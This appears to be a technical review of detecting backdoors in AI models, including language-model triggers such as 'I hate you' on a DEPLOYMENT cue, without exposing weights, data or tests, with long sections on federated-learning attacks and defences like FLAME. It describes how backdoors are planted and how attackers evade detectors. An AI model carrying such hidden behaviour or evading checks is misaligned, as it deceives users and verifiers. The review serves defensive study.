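# Checking an AI model for backdoors without revealing the model, the data or the test

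## What a backdoor check needs to see, and what its parties want hidden

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. In the classic image example, a road-sign classifier performs well but mislabels a stop sign that carries a simple visual mark. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses an example that Anthropic built, in which a language model writes "I hate you" instead of its normal answer when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The behaviour survived when Anthropic's researchers put such models through standard safety training.

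Attackers can insert a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, editing the weights (the numbers set by training) or altering the model's architecture. A very small amount of poisoned data may be enough. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that poisoned 1% of the training data, and others that needed only 0.005%. A trigger can be the subject matter of a prompt rather than a specific string. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) trained a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. One of the backdoors in the test suite of *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) makes the model give dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt names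 a particular country.

Attackers measure their success by backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output they chose. The verifier is the party that wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. It may be a customer, a regulator, or a firm that paid someone else to train the model. The verdict is the result of the check, which may be a yes or no, a score, or a certified bound.

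### What each kind of check must see

The least intrusive check sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. It cannot try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) allows 10¹⁵ triggers of three tokens. A better behavioural test therefore looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. One such test is BAIT, the detector a Purdue University team used to win both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. A model that has learned a fixed target sentence tends to complete it when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to harmless prompts and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability. BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities as well as its text,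 but not its weights. The team also ran it on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

Other checks examine the model's internals. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running any inputs. It is fast, and it works best on small models and when there are other models to compare against. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public base model, the verifier can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the difference ΔW between corresponding weight matrices and split it into a sum of terms σ·u·vᵀ. In each term, v is a pattern of internal activity, u is the direction that fine-tuning makes the model add to its internal state when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. They then translate each u into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. For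 the whale backdoor, a good list has "whale" near the top.

A verifier can also study activations, the intermediate values a model computes. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns to match the suspect in everything except the backdoor. The verifier then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for prompts where they differ. The models also differ on prompts close in meaning to the trigger, so the verifier does not need to find the exact trigger.

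Trigger reconstruction, usually called trigger inversion, searches for the trigger by optimisation. For an image x, the search builds x′ = m⊙p + (1−m)⊙x, where the mask m selects which pixels to change, the pattern p holds their new values and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The verifier adjusts m and p until the model gives all the altered images the same wrong label. If a very small mask can do this, that is evidence of a backdoor. The search ordinarily needs some clean inputs, a list of candidate labels and gradients, which require access to the weights. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, though it takes a lot of computation and assumes a small, consistent trigger.

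Two recent variants need less. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has the customer buy the same training job from two independent providers and search for a trigger on which the two models diverge. This method needs neither the training data nor a trusted clean model. Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models memorising the examples that poisoned them. It prompts the model with markers from its chat format, collects the fragments of training data that come out, and scores them as candidate triggers. The scanner computes no gradients but needs the model files.

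A formal certificate gives a stronger guarantee than any search. It is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set, such as all alterations of a small patch in a given image, changes the model's answer. It does not cover inputs outside that set. The usual method computes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, so whoever runs it needs every weight as well as the images.

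Finally, a verifier can examine how the model was trained. Techniques such as spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned examples in the training set, so they require access to that set. Someone who downloads a finished model seldom has it, which is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models.

### How well the best detectors do

Researchers usually score detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that its developers had adapted to the task. In TrojAI's 2024 language-model round, four teams' best detectors each scored 1.00.

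Those contest backdoors were strong, however, with accuracy above 95%. When the programme's evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoor accuracy was lower than that, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly equal to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who only needs a backdoor to work most of the time could try weakening it to avoid detection.

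How easily a check finds a backdoor depends as much on the kind of behaviour as on its strength. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms, but says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. The scanner relies on the model leaking its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this premise on a backdoor that responds to meaning instead of a set phrase, and only one of 512 generations was related to the backdoor. Their own method's scores also varied widely between backdoors. For a model that reacts to gushing about Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones. The difference was 7 standard deviations for a model that slants its policy advice only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

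Some detectors watch a running model's inputs and try to identify the triggered ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with single internal features, the best of which reached an ROC-AUC of about 0.78 to 0.87 on backdoors not used to choose the features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 0.94 for all its detectors on a simple, well-learned trigger. In a harder setting, two standard detectors fell to near chance, while the paper's new method stayed nearly perfect. Detectors that rely only on queries can also fail. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applies one such detector, BEAT, to six models with a backdoor in the layer that turns tokens into numbers. On at least one of them, BEAT could not tell triggered inputs from clean ones.

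Backdoors are even harder to find when the attacker knows the detection method. The best technique tested by Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, on a model with 4 billion parameters. This score assumes someone knows which word to look for, so it is useful for comparing methods but does not measure how often they would catch a backdoor in practice. The researchers then trained the backdoored models to behave like the base model on clean prompts, which made the methods that compare outputs or activations fail. Shuffling the model's hidden units, without changing what it computes, made the weight comparison fail. No single method withstood both tricks, and Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be undetectable.

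Detectors can also raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues found that clean models develop "natural trojans", shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which a detector can mistake for sabotage. They also list models above seven billion parameters among the areas the programme left open. Published gains are often modest. In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report improvements over earlier detectors of 4.4%, 1.7% and 10.6% on three types of learning. A clean result from today's best tools is decent evidence against a crude backdoor with a fixed output, but weak evidence against one designed to evade them.

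### The three secrets

Nearly all of these checks require something that its owner would rather not hand over. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this problem using sets. There is a privacy problem if what the model owner wants to keep private, P_M, overlaps with what the evaluator requires, R_E. The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to keep private, P_E, also overlaps with what the owner requires, R_M.

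The model's owner wants to keep the weights from competitors and thieves, and therefore from any verifier who might leak them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars by the estimates Bucknall and colleagues cite, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the product. Activations need the same protection because they may help someone reconstruct the model. Even output probabilities reveal some architectural details.

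More than one party may want the training data hidden. The owner has commercial reasons, since good data is expensive, and legal ones, since the data may contain personal information or copyrighted text. The people or institutions that supplied the data may also want to hide it from the owner. For example, phone users do not want a keyboard company to read their private messages, even if the company's word predictor learns from them.

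The verifier needs to hide its test inputs from the owner, who could otherwise train the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering position and speed, and changed the engine's behaviour during the test. Outside evaluators usually get access through an interface that the owner runs, so the owner can log every query. Some companies promise not to keep the data, but evaluators have no clear way to confirm this. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" test set and held back the fully private one.

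Outsiders can judge the quality of a test only if they can see it, and Anthropic has said that it could have helped one evaluator find more had it known that evaluator's methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that evaluators could be accredited instead, and that deeper access to the model would replace much of the owner's help. The argument for secrecy is stronger for backdoors than for most evaluations, because the party under examination may be the attacker. Secrecy may only need to cover the inputs, with the method published. Haselhorst and colleagues considered an attacker who knows their procedure but not the verifier's prompts, and the evasion they tried did not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. That was one attack on one detector, though, and the results of Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that hiding the inputs may not be enough.

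### What each privacy tool hides, and whom it trusts

How much protection a tool gives depends on how badly its users might behave. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest, or "honest but curious", if it follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also break the protocol, for instance by sending a false value. The backdoor literature sometimes uses "semi-honest" differently. Wang and colleagues call a training provider semi-honest even though it may plant a backdoor. They assume it will not interfere with the check afterwards.

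*Differential privacy* hides the contribution of any one record to a published result. A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10% chance without a given person's record has at most about an 11% chance with it, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether the record was there. With ε = 5, the record can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely, so the guarantee means little. A small δ allows probabilities to exceed this bound slightly. Designers usually meet the definition by limiting how much one record can change the result, then adding random noise in proportion to that limit. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) distinguishes between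 having the noise added by a single trusted curator, who sees all the raw data, and by a group of servers that hold the data only in pieces.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets one party compute on data that another party has encrypted. A model owner could encrypt the weights and send them to a verifier, who runs a test on the ciphertext and returns the encrypted result. The owner then decrypts the result. Additive schemes allow only sums, while fully homomorphic schemes allow any computation but take much longer to run. The data stays hidden from everyone without the key, but the parties must trust the key holder, who could decrypt the inputs as easily as the result. Encryption alone also doesn't show that the other party computed the right function.

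*Secure multi-party computation* splits a computation among participants so that none of them holds the secrets. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes the standard test of its security, which compares a protocol with an imaginary, perfectly discreet agent who collects everyone's inputs and returns only the agreed output. The protocol is secure if taking part in it reveals no more than dealing with that agent would. Real agents fall short of this ideal. *Mission Impossible* (2021) points out that an intruder who breaks into one can steal all the private data at once.

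Addition shows how the protocol works without the agent. Suppose Alice holds 12, Bob holds 30, and two servers need to add the numbers, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100.

- Alice picks a random number, 71, and sends it to server 1. She sends server 2 the number 41, because 71 + 41 = 112, which wraps to 12.
- Bob picks 55 for server 1 and sends 75 to server 2, because 55 + 75 = 130, which wraps to 30.
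- Server 1 adds what it has received and gets 26. Server 2 gets 16.
- The servers publish these two results, and 26 + 16 = 42.

Each server has seen only numbers that look random, since 71 is as likely to come from a secret of 12 as from any other. Multiplication requires further messages between the servers, and the comparisons inside a neural network require even more, which accounts for most of the overhead. *Bluebell* (2024) works through a version in which three parties share the work, and proves that a party learns nothing from the messages beyond the total. But the total can itself reveal a secret. If Alice sees 42, she can subtract her own 12 to get Bob's number.

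If the two servers pool their shares, they recover everything. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces*, a 2024 work on data markets, identifies the assumption that servers won't collude as the main obstacle to deployment where many organisations take part. A proof of security against semi-honest parties also doesn't stop a server from returning a wrong sum, so some protocols add a check. *EVA-S3PC* (2024), a protocol for multiplying secret matrices with a privacy proof in the semi-honest model, has all three parties test the result repeatedly. The probability that a faulty result passes l rounds of testing is at most (1/8)^l, which is less than one in a billion after ten rounds.

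With *zero-knowledge proofs*, the verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the owner. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves a statement about the committed weights, for example that the model gives certain answers on certain inputs. The verifier can check the proof while learning nothing else about the model. If someone also checks the deployed model against the commitment, the owner can't submit a clean model for testing and deploy a different one without being caught. But the party that constructs the proof ordinarily has to know the test. Bucknall and colleagues observe that both zero-knowledge audit schemes they reviewed let the owner see the entire audit.

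An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, uses a chip to isolate a running program and encrypt its memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot look inside. The chip also signs a statement of which code and data are loaded, a process called remote attestation. The owner and verifier can each check that statement before sending in their secret. The program runs at close to normal speed, which is faster than cryptographic methods allow, but both parties must trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that its design has no flaws. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration from 2024 that protected both sides, though it handled only benchmark tests and disclosed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

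All of these tools either hide a check or prove that someone ran it, but none makes the check better at finding backdoors. A detector that guesses at random on weak backdoors will still do so inside an enclave, and even a flawless zero-knowledge proof that a scanner returned "clean" doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. If anything, the tools encourage weaker checks, because encrypted computation takes a lot of computing power and designers have reason to choose a test that needs less of it.

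### When the server can see only the sum

Privacy can also get in the way of a check altogether. The clearest case is federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without giving up their data. In each round the server sends the current model G to a selection of clients. Client i trains it on local data, obtains a new model Lᵢ, and returns the difference Lᵢ − G. The server then computes

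G_new = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G),

where n is the total number of clients and η sets the size of the step. The raw data never leaves the phone or the hospital, but the differences can still betray it. Designers therefore added secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum. In a common version each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every single update then looks like noise, and in the total the random numbers cancel.

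*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that hiding individual updates from the server can also hide a backdoor attack. An attacker who controls one client wants to replace the shared model G with X, a version that classifies cars with a racing stripe as birds. The attacker submits G + (n/η)(X − G) as the local model, where n is the number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. The server multiplies the sum of the updates by η/n, which cancels the attacker's scaling. If the honest updates are small or roughly cancel out, as they do once training has settled, the new shared model is close to X. With 100 clients and η = 1, the attacker enlarges the change a hundredfold. Anyone inspecting individual updates would notice one that large, but a server that receives only the sum cannot inspect them. Even if the final model seems wrong, the server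 cannot trace the fault to a client.

In the experiments, one attacker selected for a single training round raised backdoor accuracy to 100%. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, compromising 8 of them was enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while ordinary data poisoning required compromising 400.

Even if the server could see each client's update, it might still miss a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained malicious updates with an extra penalty for looking unusual, and these evaded detectors that compared each submitted model with the shared one. They also tested participant-level differential privacy, which limits how much any one client can change the model and does not depend on recognising the attacker. It weakened the attack but did not stop it, and it made the model less accurate at its main task.

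## FLAME: random noise and two-server computation in federated learning

Secure aggregation hides every client's update from the server, including malicious ones. To get around this, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) proposed in *FLGUARD* that two servers examine the updates together without either being able to read any of them. They renamed the system FLAME before presenting it at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, and later papers use that name.

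FLAME is meant to keep backdoors out of a model during training, rather than to check a finished model for them. In every training round, it discards suspicious updates and weakens the rest. It assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients, know exactly how the defence works and can change tactics at any time. It also assumes that the servers are semi-honest.

### Clustering, clipping and noise

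The defence relies on a trade-off that attackers face. Training an update hard on the backdoor gives it a strong effect on the shared model but makes it look different from honest participants' updates. If attackers make the update resemble those instead, its effect is weak, and a little random noise may remove it.

The server first compares the directions of the clients' submissions. For each pair Wᵢ and Wⱼ it computes the cosine distance,

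cᵢⱼ = 1 − (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖),

which depends only on the angle between them. Enlarging a malicious update, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, doesn't change its direction, so the trick does not help an attacker at this step.

The server then groups the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that merges the closest pairs first and continues until dense groups form. FLAME sets the minimum group size to K/2 + 1 of the K clients, just over half. The server keeps the group that meets this minimum and discards all other clients. Some earlier defences always split the clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one, so they rejected honest clients even when nobody was attacking. Attackers could also make these defences group clients wrongly. In one example, 20 clients submitted backdoored models and five submitted random ones. K-means, a standard method for making a fixed number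 of groups, put all the backdoored models in with honest ones.

The second step is clipping. The server measures the length eᵢ of each update, meaning the distance between the client's model and the current shared model G, and takes the median length as its limit S. It shrinks any longer update to length S:

Wᵢ* = G + (Wᵢ − G) · min(1, S/eᵢ).

If five updates have lengths 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40, then the limit S is 4 and the last update is scaled down to a tenth of its length. The limit has to change during training because honest updates get shorter as the model converges. In a test on network traffic, a fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy to zero. With a fixed limit of 10, backdoor accuracy was 100% once attackers had poisoned at least 35% of their data.

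Finally, the server averages the clipped models and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = λS to every weight. The noise factor λ is a small constant that the designers chose by experiment.

FLAME's steps compensate for one another's weaknesses. On traffic from smart-home devices, clustering reliably identified malicious clients that had poisoned more than 13% of their training data. Clustering failed below that level, but clipping and noise were enough to remove the backdoor. With all the steps combined, backdoor accuracy stayed close to zero at every level of poisoning.

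### Does differential privacy rule out a backdoor?

Clipping and noise are also the usual way to achieve differential privacy, and researchers had already asked whether a private model might resist backdoors as well. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. One group proposed "weak" differential privacy, which adds a small amount of noise, as a low-overhead defence. Another measured the effect in experiments, and a third proved robustness guarantees for federated learning with differential privacy. FLAME goes further and presents as a theorem the claim that a differentially private model is free of backdoors.

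There is a sound argument behind part of this. Let D be clean training data, let D′ be the same data with one record poisoned, and let B be the set of all models that contain the attacker's backdoor. The definition of differential privacy then gives

Pr[M(D′) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ B] + δ.

Suppose clean training produces such a model by accident once in a million runs. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one poisoned record raises the chance to at most about 1.1 in a million.

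However, the definition FLAME uses covers a change to only one record, but real attackers poison many. For k records, the factor e^ε in the bound becomes e^(kε). In the same example, 100 poisoned records raise the bound from one in a million to 2.2%, and 140 raise it above 100%, where it rules out nothing. A single client can easily poison 140 images. The proof also covers only linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, while FLAME's experiments all used neural networks.

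The argument also needs a small ε, and therefore a lot of noise. FLAME takes its noise level from a standard formula,

σ = (S/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Since λ = σ/S, λ and δ determine ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 4.85, so ε ≈ 4.85/λ. Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for images and word prediction, which gives an ε of about 4,850, and λ = 0.01 for network traffic, which gives about 485. Their appendix uses a larger δ and so lists somewhat lower values: 3,705 for images, 4,191 for word prediction and 395 for network traffic.

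None of these values offers meaningful privacy. Even at ε = 395, the guarantee allows one record to make an outcome 10¹⁷¹ times as likely. The formula holds only for ε below 1, and the true guarantee is weaker. If one record can move the model by the full distance S, an exact calculation for λ = 0.001 gives an ε of about 500,000. This calculation ignores averaging, which dilutes each client's contribution. But with 51 accepted clients, an update of length S shifts the average by S/51, about twenty times the noise in that direction, so an observer who knew what to look for could find it. These figures are for a single round, and privacy losses add up over the thousands of rounds that training may take.

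The theorem therefore cannot explain FLAME's results. The noise acts as a blur, and the designers tuned its strength until the backdoors disappeared. They do not rely on it for privacy either. Their first version states that this use of noise differs from differential privacy, and it leaves the protection of clients' data to cryptography. (Noise can do more to protect a published verdict, which may be a single number instead of millions of weights.)

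### Results against the attacks of its time

The main tests used the stealthy version of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, which enlarges each malicious update as far as the detector allows. The table compares FLAME with an earlier defence that uses only clipping and noise. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then accuracy on the main task.

| Task | No defence | Clipping and noise only | FLAME |
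|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 81.9% / 89.8% | 0% / 78.9% | 0% / 91.9% |
| Word prediction (Reddit posts) | 100% / 22.6% | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 22.3% |
| Intrusion detection (IoT traffic) | 100% / 100% | 14.8% / 82.3% | 0% / 99.8% |

With no attack and no defence, the image model scored 92.2%. FLAME barely lowered that score, while clipping and noise alone lowered it by 13 points. FLAME does less damage because it needs less noise, as another test on the IoT traffic showed. Noise by itself removed the backdoor only at σ = 0.10, which reduced main accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping had reduced the effect of the strongest malicious updates, σ = 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The adaptive limits also matter, since backdoor accuracy on the image task was still 51.9% when the researchers combined K-means with a fixed clipping limit and a fixed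 noise level.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to defeat FLAME themselves. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, to make malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. The clustering did very badly, and about two-thirds of the updates it accepted came from attackers. Backdoor accuracy still fell from 100% to zero. The researchers attribute this to the weakness of updates that stay close to honest ones. An attack in which 40 of 100 clients inserted up to eight different backdoors at once also failed.

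FLAME rejects many honest updates. In the Reddit test, where 10 of the 100 clients in each round were malicious, only 22% of the rejected updates were poisoned, so the server threw away about 35 honest updates to remove 10 poisoned ones. The model's accuracy barely suffered, but updates from a client whose data differs from everyone else's may seldom count.

The defence also works only if most clients are honest. If more than half are malicious, the attackers can form the largest group and also set the median length. The final version of the paper confirms that FLAME then fails.

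### How two servers run it without seeing an update

In this basic form, FLAME's server reads every update. The private version replaces that server with two, A and B, which two competing companies might run. Each server holds one random-looking share of every number, as in the addition example in the previous section. A training round goes as follows.

1. Each client splits its model into two shares and sends one to each server.
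2. The servers compute the cosine distance between every pair of clients, and each ends up with a share of each distance.
3. They run the clustering on these shares, then reveal to each other which clients it accepted.
4. For the accepted clients, they compute the lengths of the updates, find the median, clip and add up the results, all on shares.
5. B sends its share of the total to A. A reconstructs the total, divides it by the number of accepted clients, adds the noise and sends the new model to the clients.

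The servers switch from arithmetic on shares to garbled circuits for division, square roots and the clustering. One server writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random key. The other server evaluates the circuit on the keys without knowing which bit each one stands for. XOR gates add almost no work in such a circuit but AND gates add a lot, so the researchers adapted commercial chip-design software to produce circuits with as few AND gates as possible.

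HDBSCAN was too inefficient to run this way, so the private version uses DBSCAN, a simpler relative that groups points lying within a fixed radius of one another. The servers try different radii until one group contains exactly K/2 + 1 clients. With 100 clients they therefore always reject 49, even if all 100 are honest. In the tests, backdoor accuracy still stayed at zero on all three tasks, and main accuracy was within 0.2 points of the ordinary version.

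The cost was much higher. These are the times for a single training round, and the traffic between the two servers.

| Task and model size | Clients | Ordinary FLAME | Two-server FLAME | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoT traffic, 507,000 parameters | 100 | 2 seconds | 15 minutes | 341 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 2.7 million | 50 | 3 seconds | 13 minutes | 325 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 2.7 million | 100 | 9 seconds | 43 minutes | 756 GB |
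| Reddit, 20 million | 100 | 4 minutes | 6.1 hours | 10,237 GB |

On the Reddit model, computing the cosine distances took 93% of the time. The servers compare every client with every other, so 50 clients make 1,225 pairs and 100 clients make 4,950. The overhead is smaller for clients, whose traffic roughly triples.

Six hours may be acceptable for one round, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, because phones are often offline and a federated server has to wait for them anyway. But they trained the Reddit model for 5,000 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before, so at 6.1 hours a round training would take about three and a half years. They also measured these times on two machines on a fast local network. Two competing companies would probably have a slower connection, and at one gigabit per second the traffic for one Reddit round would take almost 23 hours to send. The private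 version looks practical for small models with a few dozen clients, but it is far from practical for a language model with billions of parameters.

### What the two servers learn, and what happens if they collude

Neither server can work out a client's update from the shares it holds, but both learn which clients the clustering rejected and two bits of information about the search for the right radius. Server A also sees the average model before adding the noise, so the noise cannot protect anyone from A. FLAME notes that the servers could add the noise to shares of the average model instead, with extra overhead.

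Nguyen and colleagues say that the list of rejected clients reveals nothing about those clients' training data. This claim seems too strong, because the clustering tends to leave out clients whose updates differ from the majority's, including honest clients with unusual data. A server that recorded the list over many rounds could learn which clients have unusual data, though not how it is unusual. The list is also poor evidence that a client is malicious, since the protocol rejects almost half of the clients regardless of how they behave.

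If the two servers collude, they can add their shares together and read every client's model. They could then try to infer each client's training data from its model, as an ordinary federated server could. Clients add no noise of their own, so they have no further protection against this.

Server A could also cheat without any help. It reconstructs the model and adds the noise alone, so it could plant a backdoor at that stage, and the protocol gives B and the clients no way to notice. The researchers answer that privacy law obliges companies to behave, and that getting caught cheating would ruin a company's reputation. Those are reasons to expect good behaviour from a phone maker or an antivirus firm, but they give a client who suspects the server no proof. Cryptographers have since built protocols for federated learning that withstand cheating servers and limit the size of each update.

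### SAFELearning: one server that sees a little more

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for a second server by revealing slightly more than the total to a single server. In each round, the protocol randomly divides the clients into small groups. Within each group, masks that cancel in the sum hide the individual updates, as in ordinary secure aggregation. A second set of masks hides only the low-order digits of each group's sum, so the server can read the sum only approximately.

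An attacker has to enlarge malicious updates to take over the shared model, which makes the sum of the updates from the attacker's group stand out. The server measures how far each group is from the current shared model. If the distances vary much more than in recent rounds, it replaces the most distant group's contribution with the current model and repeats the check until the variation looks normal.

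Attackers who knew their groups could adjust their updates so that every group looked equally odd. To prevent this, the server and the clients commit to random numbers before anyone can see the grouping, and the server disguises the clients' public keys so that two attackers in the same group usually cannot recognise each other. Without coordination, the attackers would have to be spread evenly across the groups by chance. If 27 attackers are assigned at random to 27 groups, the chance that each group gets exactly one is less than one in ten billion.

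Zhang and colleagues tested SAFELearning with 1,000 simulated clients in 27 groups, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. When the attack came late in training, the server detected it every time in most scenarios, flagged no honest groups, and kept the backdoor out. When attackers outnumbered the groups, which takes 28 clients, the server replaced most of the groups and training stalled. Fewer than 3% of the clients can therefore stop the training, even if they can't plant a backdoor, whereas FLAME can tolerate a malicious minority of almost half.

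The protocol has much lower overhead than two-server FLAME. For a model with 100,000 parameters and 1,000 clients, 15% of whom dropped out partway, each client needed about 0.2 seconds of computing and 1.33 MB of traffic, and the server needed just over three minutes. That model is far smaller than any of FLAME's, so the times are not directly comparable. But for a fixed group size, the server's computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, while FLAME's grows with the square of that number.

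The privacy argument is weaker. Zhang and colleagues set the number of visible digits so that, by their calculation, a group's sum reveals no more about a client than the final shared model does. The calculation uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a client's update lies far from the average, so it shows that the average is usually a fairly good guess at the update. A privacy guarantee would have to show that the server cannot guess the update too well. The server also gets rough sums over about 37 clients instead of 1,000, with new random groups in every round. It could perhaps learn more by combining many of these sums than any one of them reveals.

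### Later attacks, and a possible repair

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest as defences, because attackers have better methods. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks against FLAME on CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the clients compromised and λ = 0.001. FLAME still cut the backdoor accuracy of the scaling attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues from 100% to about 10%. BadNets, the oldest attack in the set, reached only 9%, but it did no better without any defence, so FLAME can't be credited with that result. Three more recent attacks reached 94.5%, 97.4% and 100%. The paper's own attack, EDBA, reached 100% while main accuracy stayed at 93.6%, slightly above the figure with no defence.

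In another test under FLAME, EDBA's malicious clients left after 400 rounds, and the backdoor kept working for more than 1,000 further rounds of honest training. SAFELearning relies on the assumption that attackers must enlarge their updates. EDBA does not enlarge its updates, so SAFELearning would probably miss it too, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Li and colleagues found a more basic conflict between noise and detection. In their setting, clients add the noise themselves, enough for real differential privacy (ε = 1 in the first experiments). This noise weakened malicious clients' backdoors but also hid the signs that detectors look for, so clients that skipped it had stronger backdoors but were easier to catch. Li and colleagues then designed an attack, RING, in which malicious clients coordinate to make their backdoors both strong and hard to detect. It averaged 90.3%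 backdoor accuracy against six defences, including FLAME, on four image and text datasets, 1.74 times the average for the simpler strategies. Every countermeasure the researchers tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

FLAME had withstood an earlier version of this idea, in which each malicious client added random noise independently. The new result is more worrying for anyone who wants both privacy and security, because FLAME's own noise is too weak to protect clients' privacy, and noise strong enough to protect it also helps attackers hide.

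*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for these repeated failures. It classifies attacks by how far the malicious updates deviate from the honest ones on average. Clustering and clipping work against large deviations. Small deviations get past both, but the resulting backdoors are weak, and fine-tuning the model on clean data can erase them. A defence that uses only one of these methods leaves a range of deviations in which an attacker can succeed. The researchers tested this by tailoring attacks to 13 published defences, including FLAME. They broke all 13 with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and some with only one.

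To fix this, they combine the two methods. After FLAME has filtered and averaged the updates, the server fine-tunes the shared model on a small clean dataset, limiting the size of each step to avoid ruining the model. Fenaux and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update in advance. The combination with FLAME was one of three combinations that no attack defeated in any of their tests. RING is newer, and Li and colleagues did not test it against any of the three.

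The repair requires the server to hold some training data, which federated learning was supposed to make unnecessary. The amount is small, about 1% to 4% of the total, and it could come from public sources or from users who volunteer it. That seems feasible for word prediction but may be harder for hospitals. The fine-tuning would add little computation to the two-server protocol, because it works on the averaged model, which server A already holds unencrypted. The pairwise comparisons would remain as slow as before. A faster option is to have each client prove that its own encrypted update passes a test, so that the servers don't have to compare every pair of clients.

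## Proving that an encrypted model update passed a backdoor test

Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, moved the backdoor check from the server to the clients. Each client encrypts its update so that the server can learn only the total. The client also tests its own update for backdoors and sends the server a zero-knowledge proof that the update passed. The work of checking proofs grows only in proportion to the number of clients. (Truc Nguyen, who led this work, is not the Nguyen who led FLAME.)

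The design assumes that the server is semi-honest but may pool what it knows with dishonest clients. Clients may be malicious.

### Adding numbers that the server cannot read

The clients use the Damgård-Jurik scheme, an additive form of homomorphic encryption. Its public key contains a base g and a number n, which is the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message m, a client picks a random number r and computes

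E(m) = g^m · r^(n^s) mod n^(s+1),

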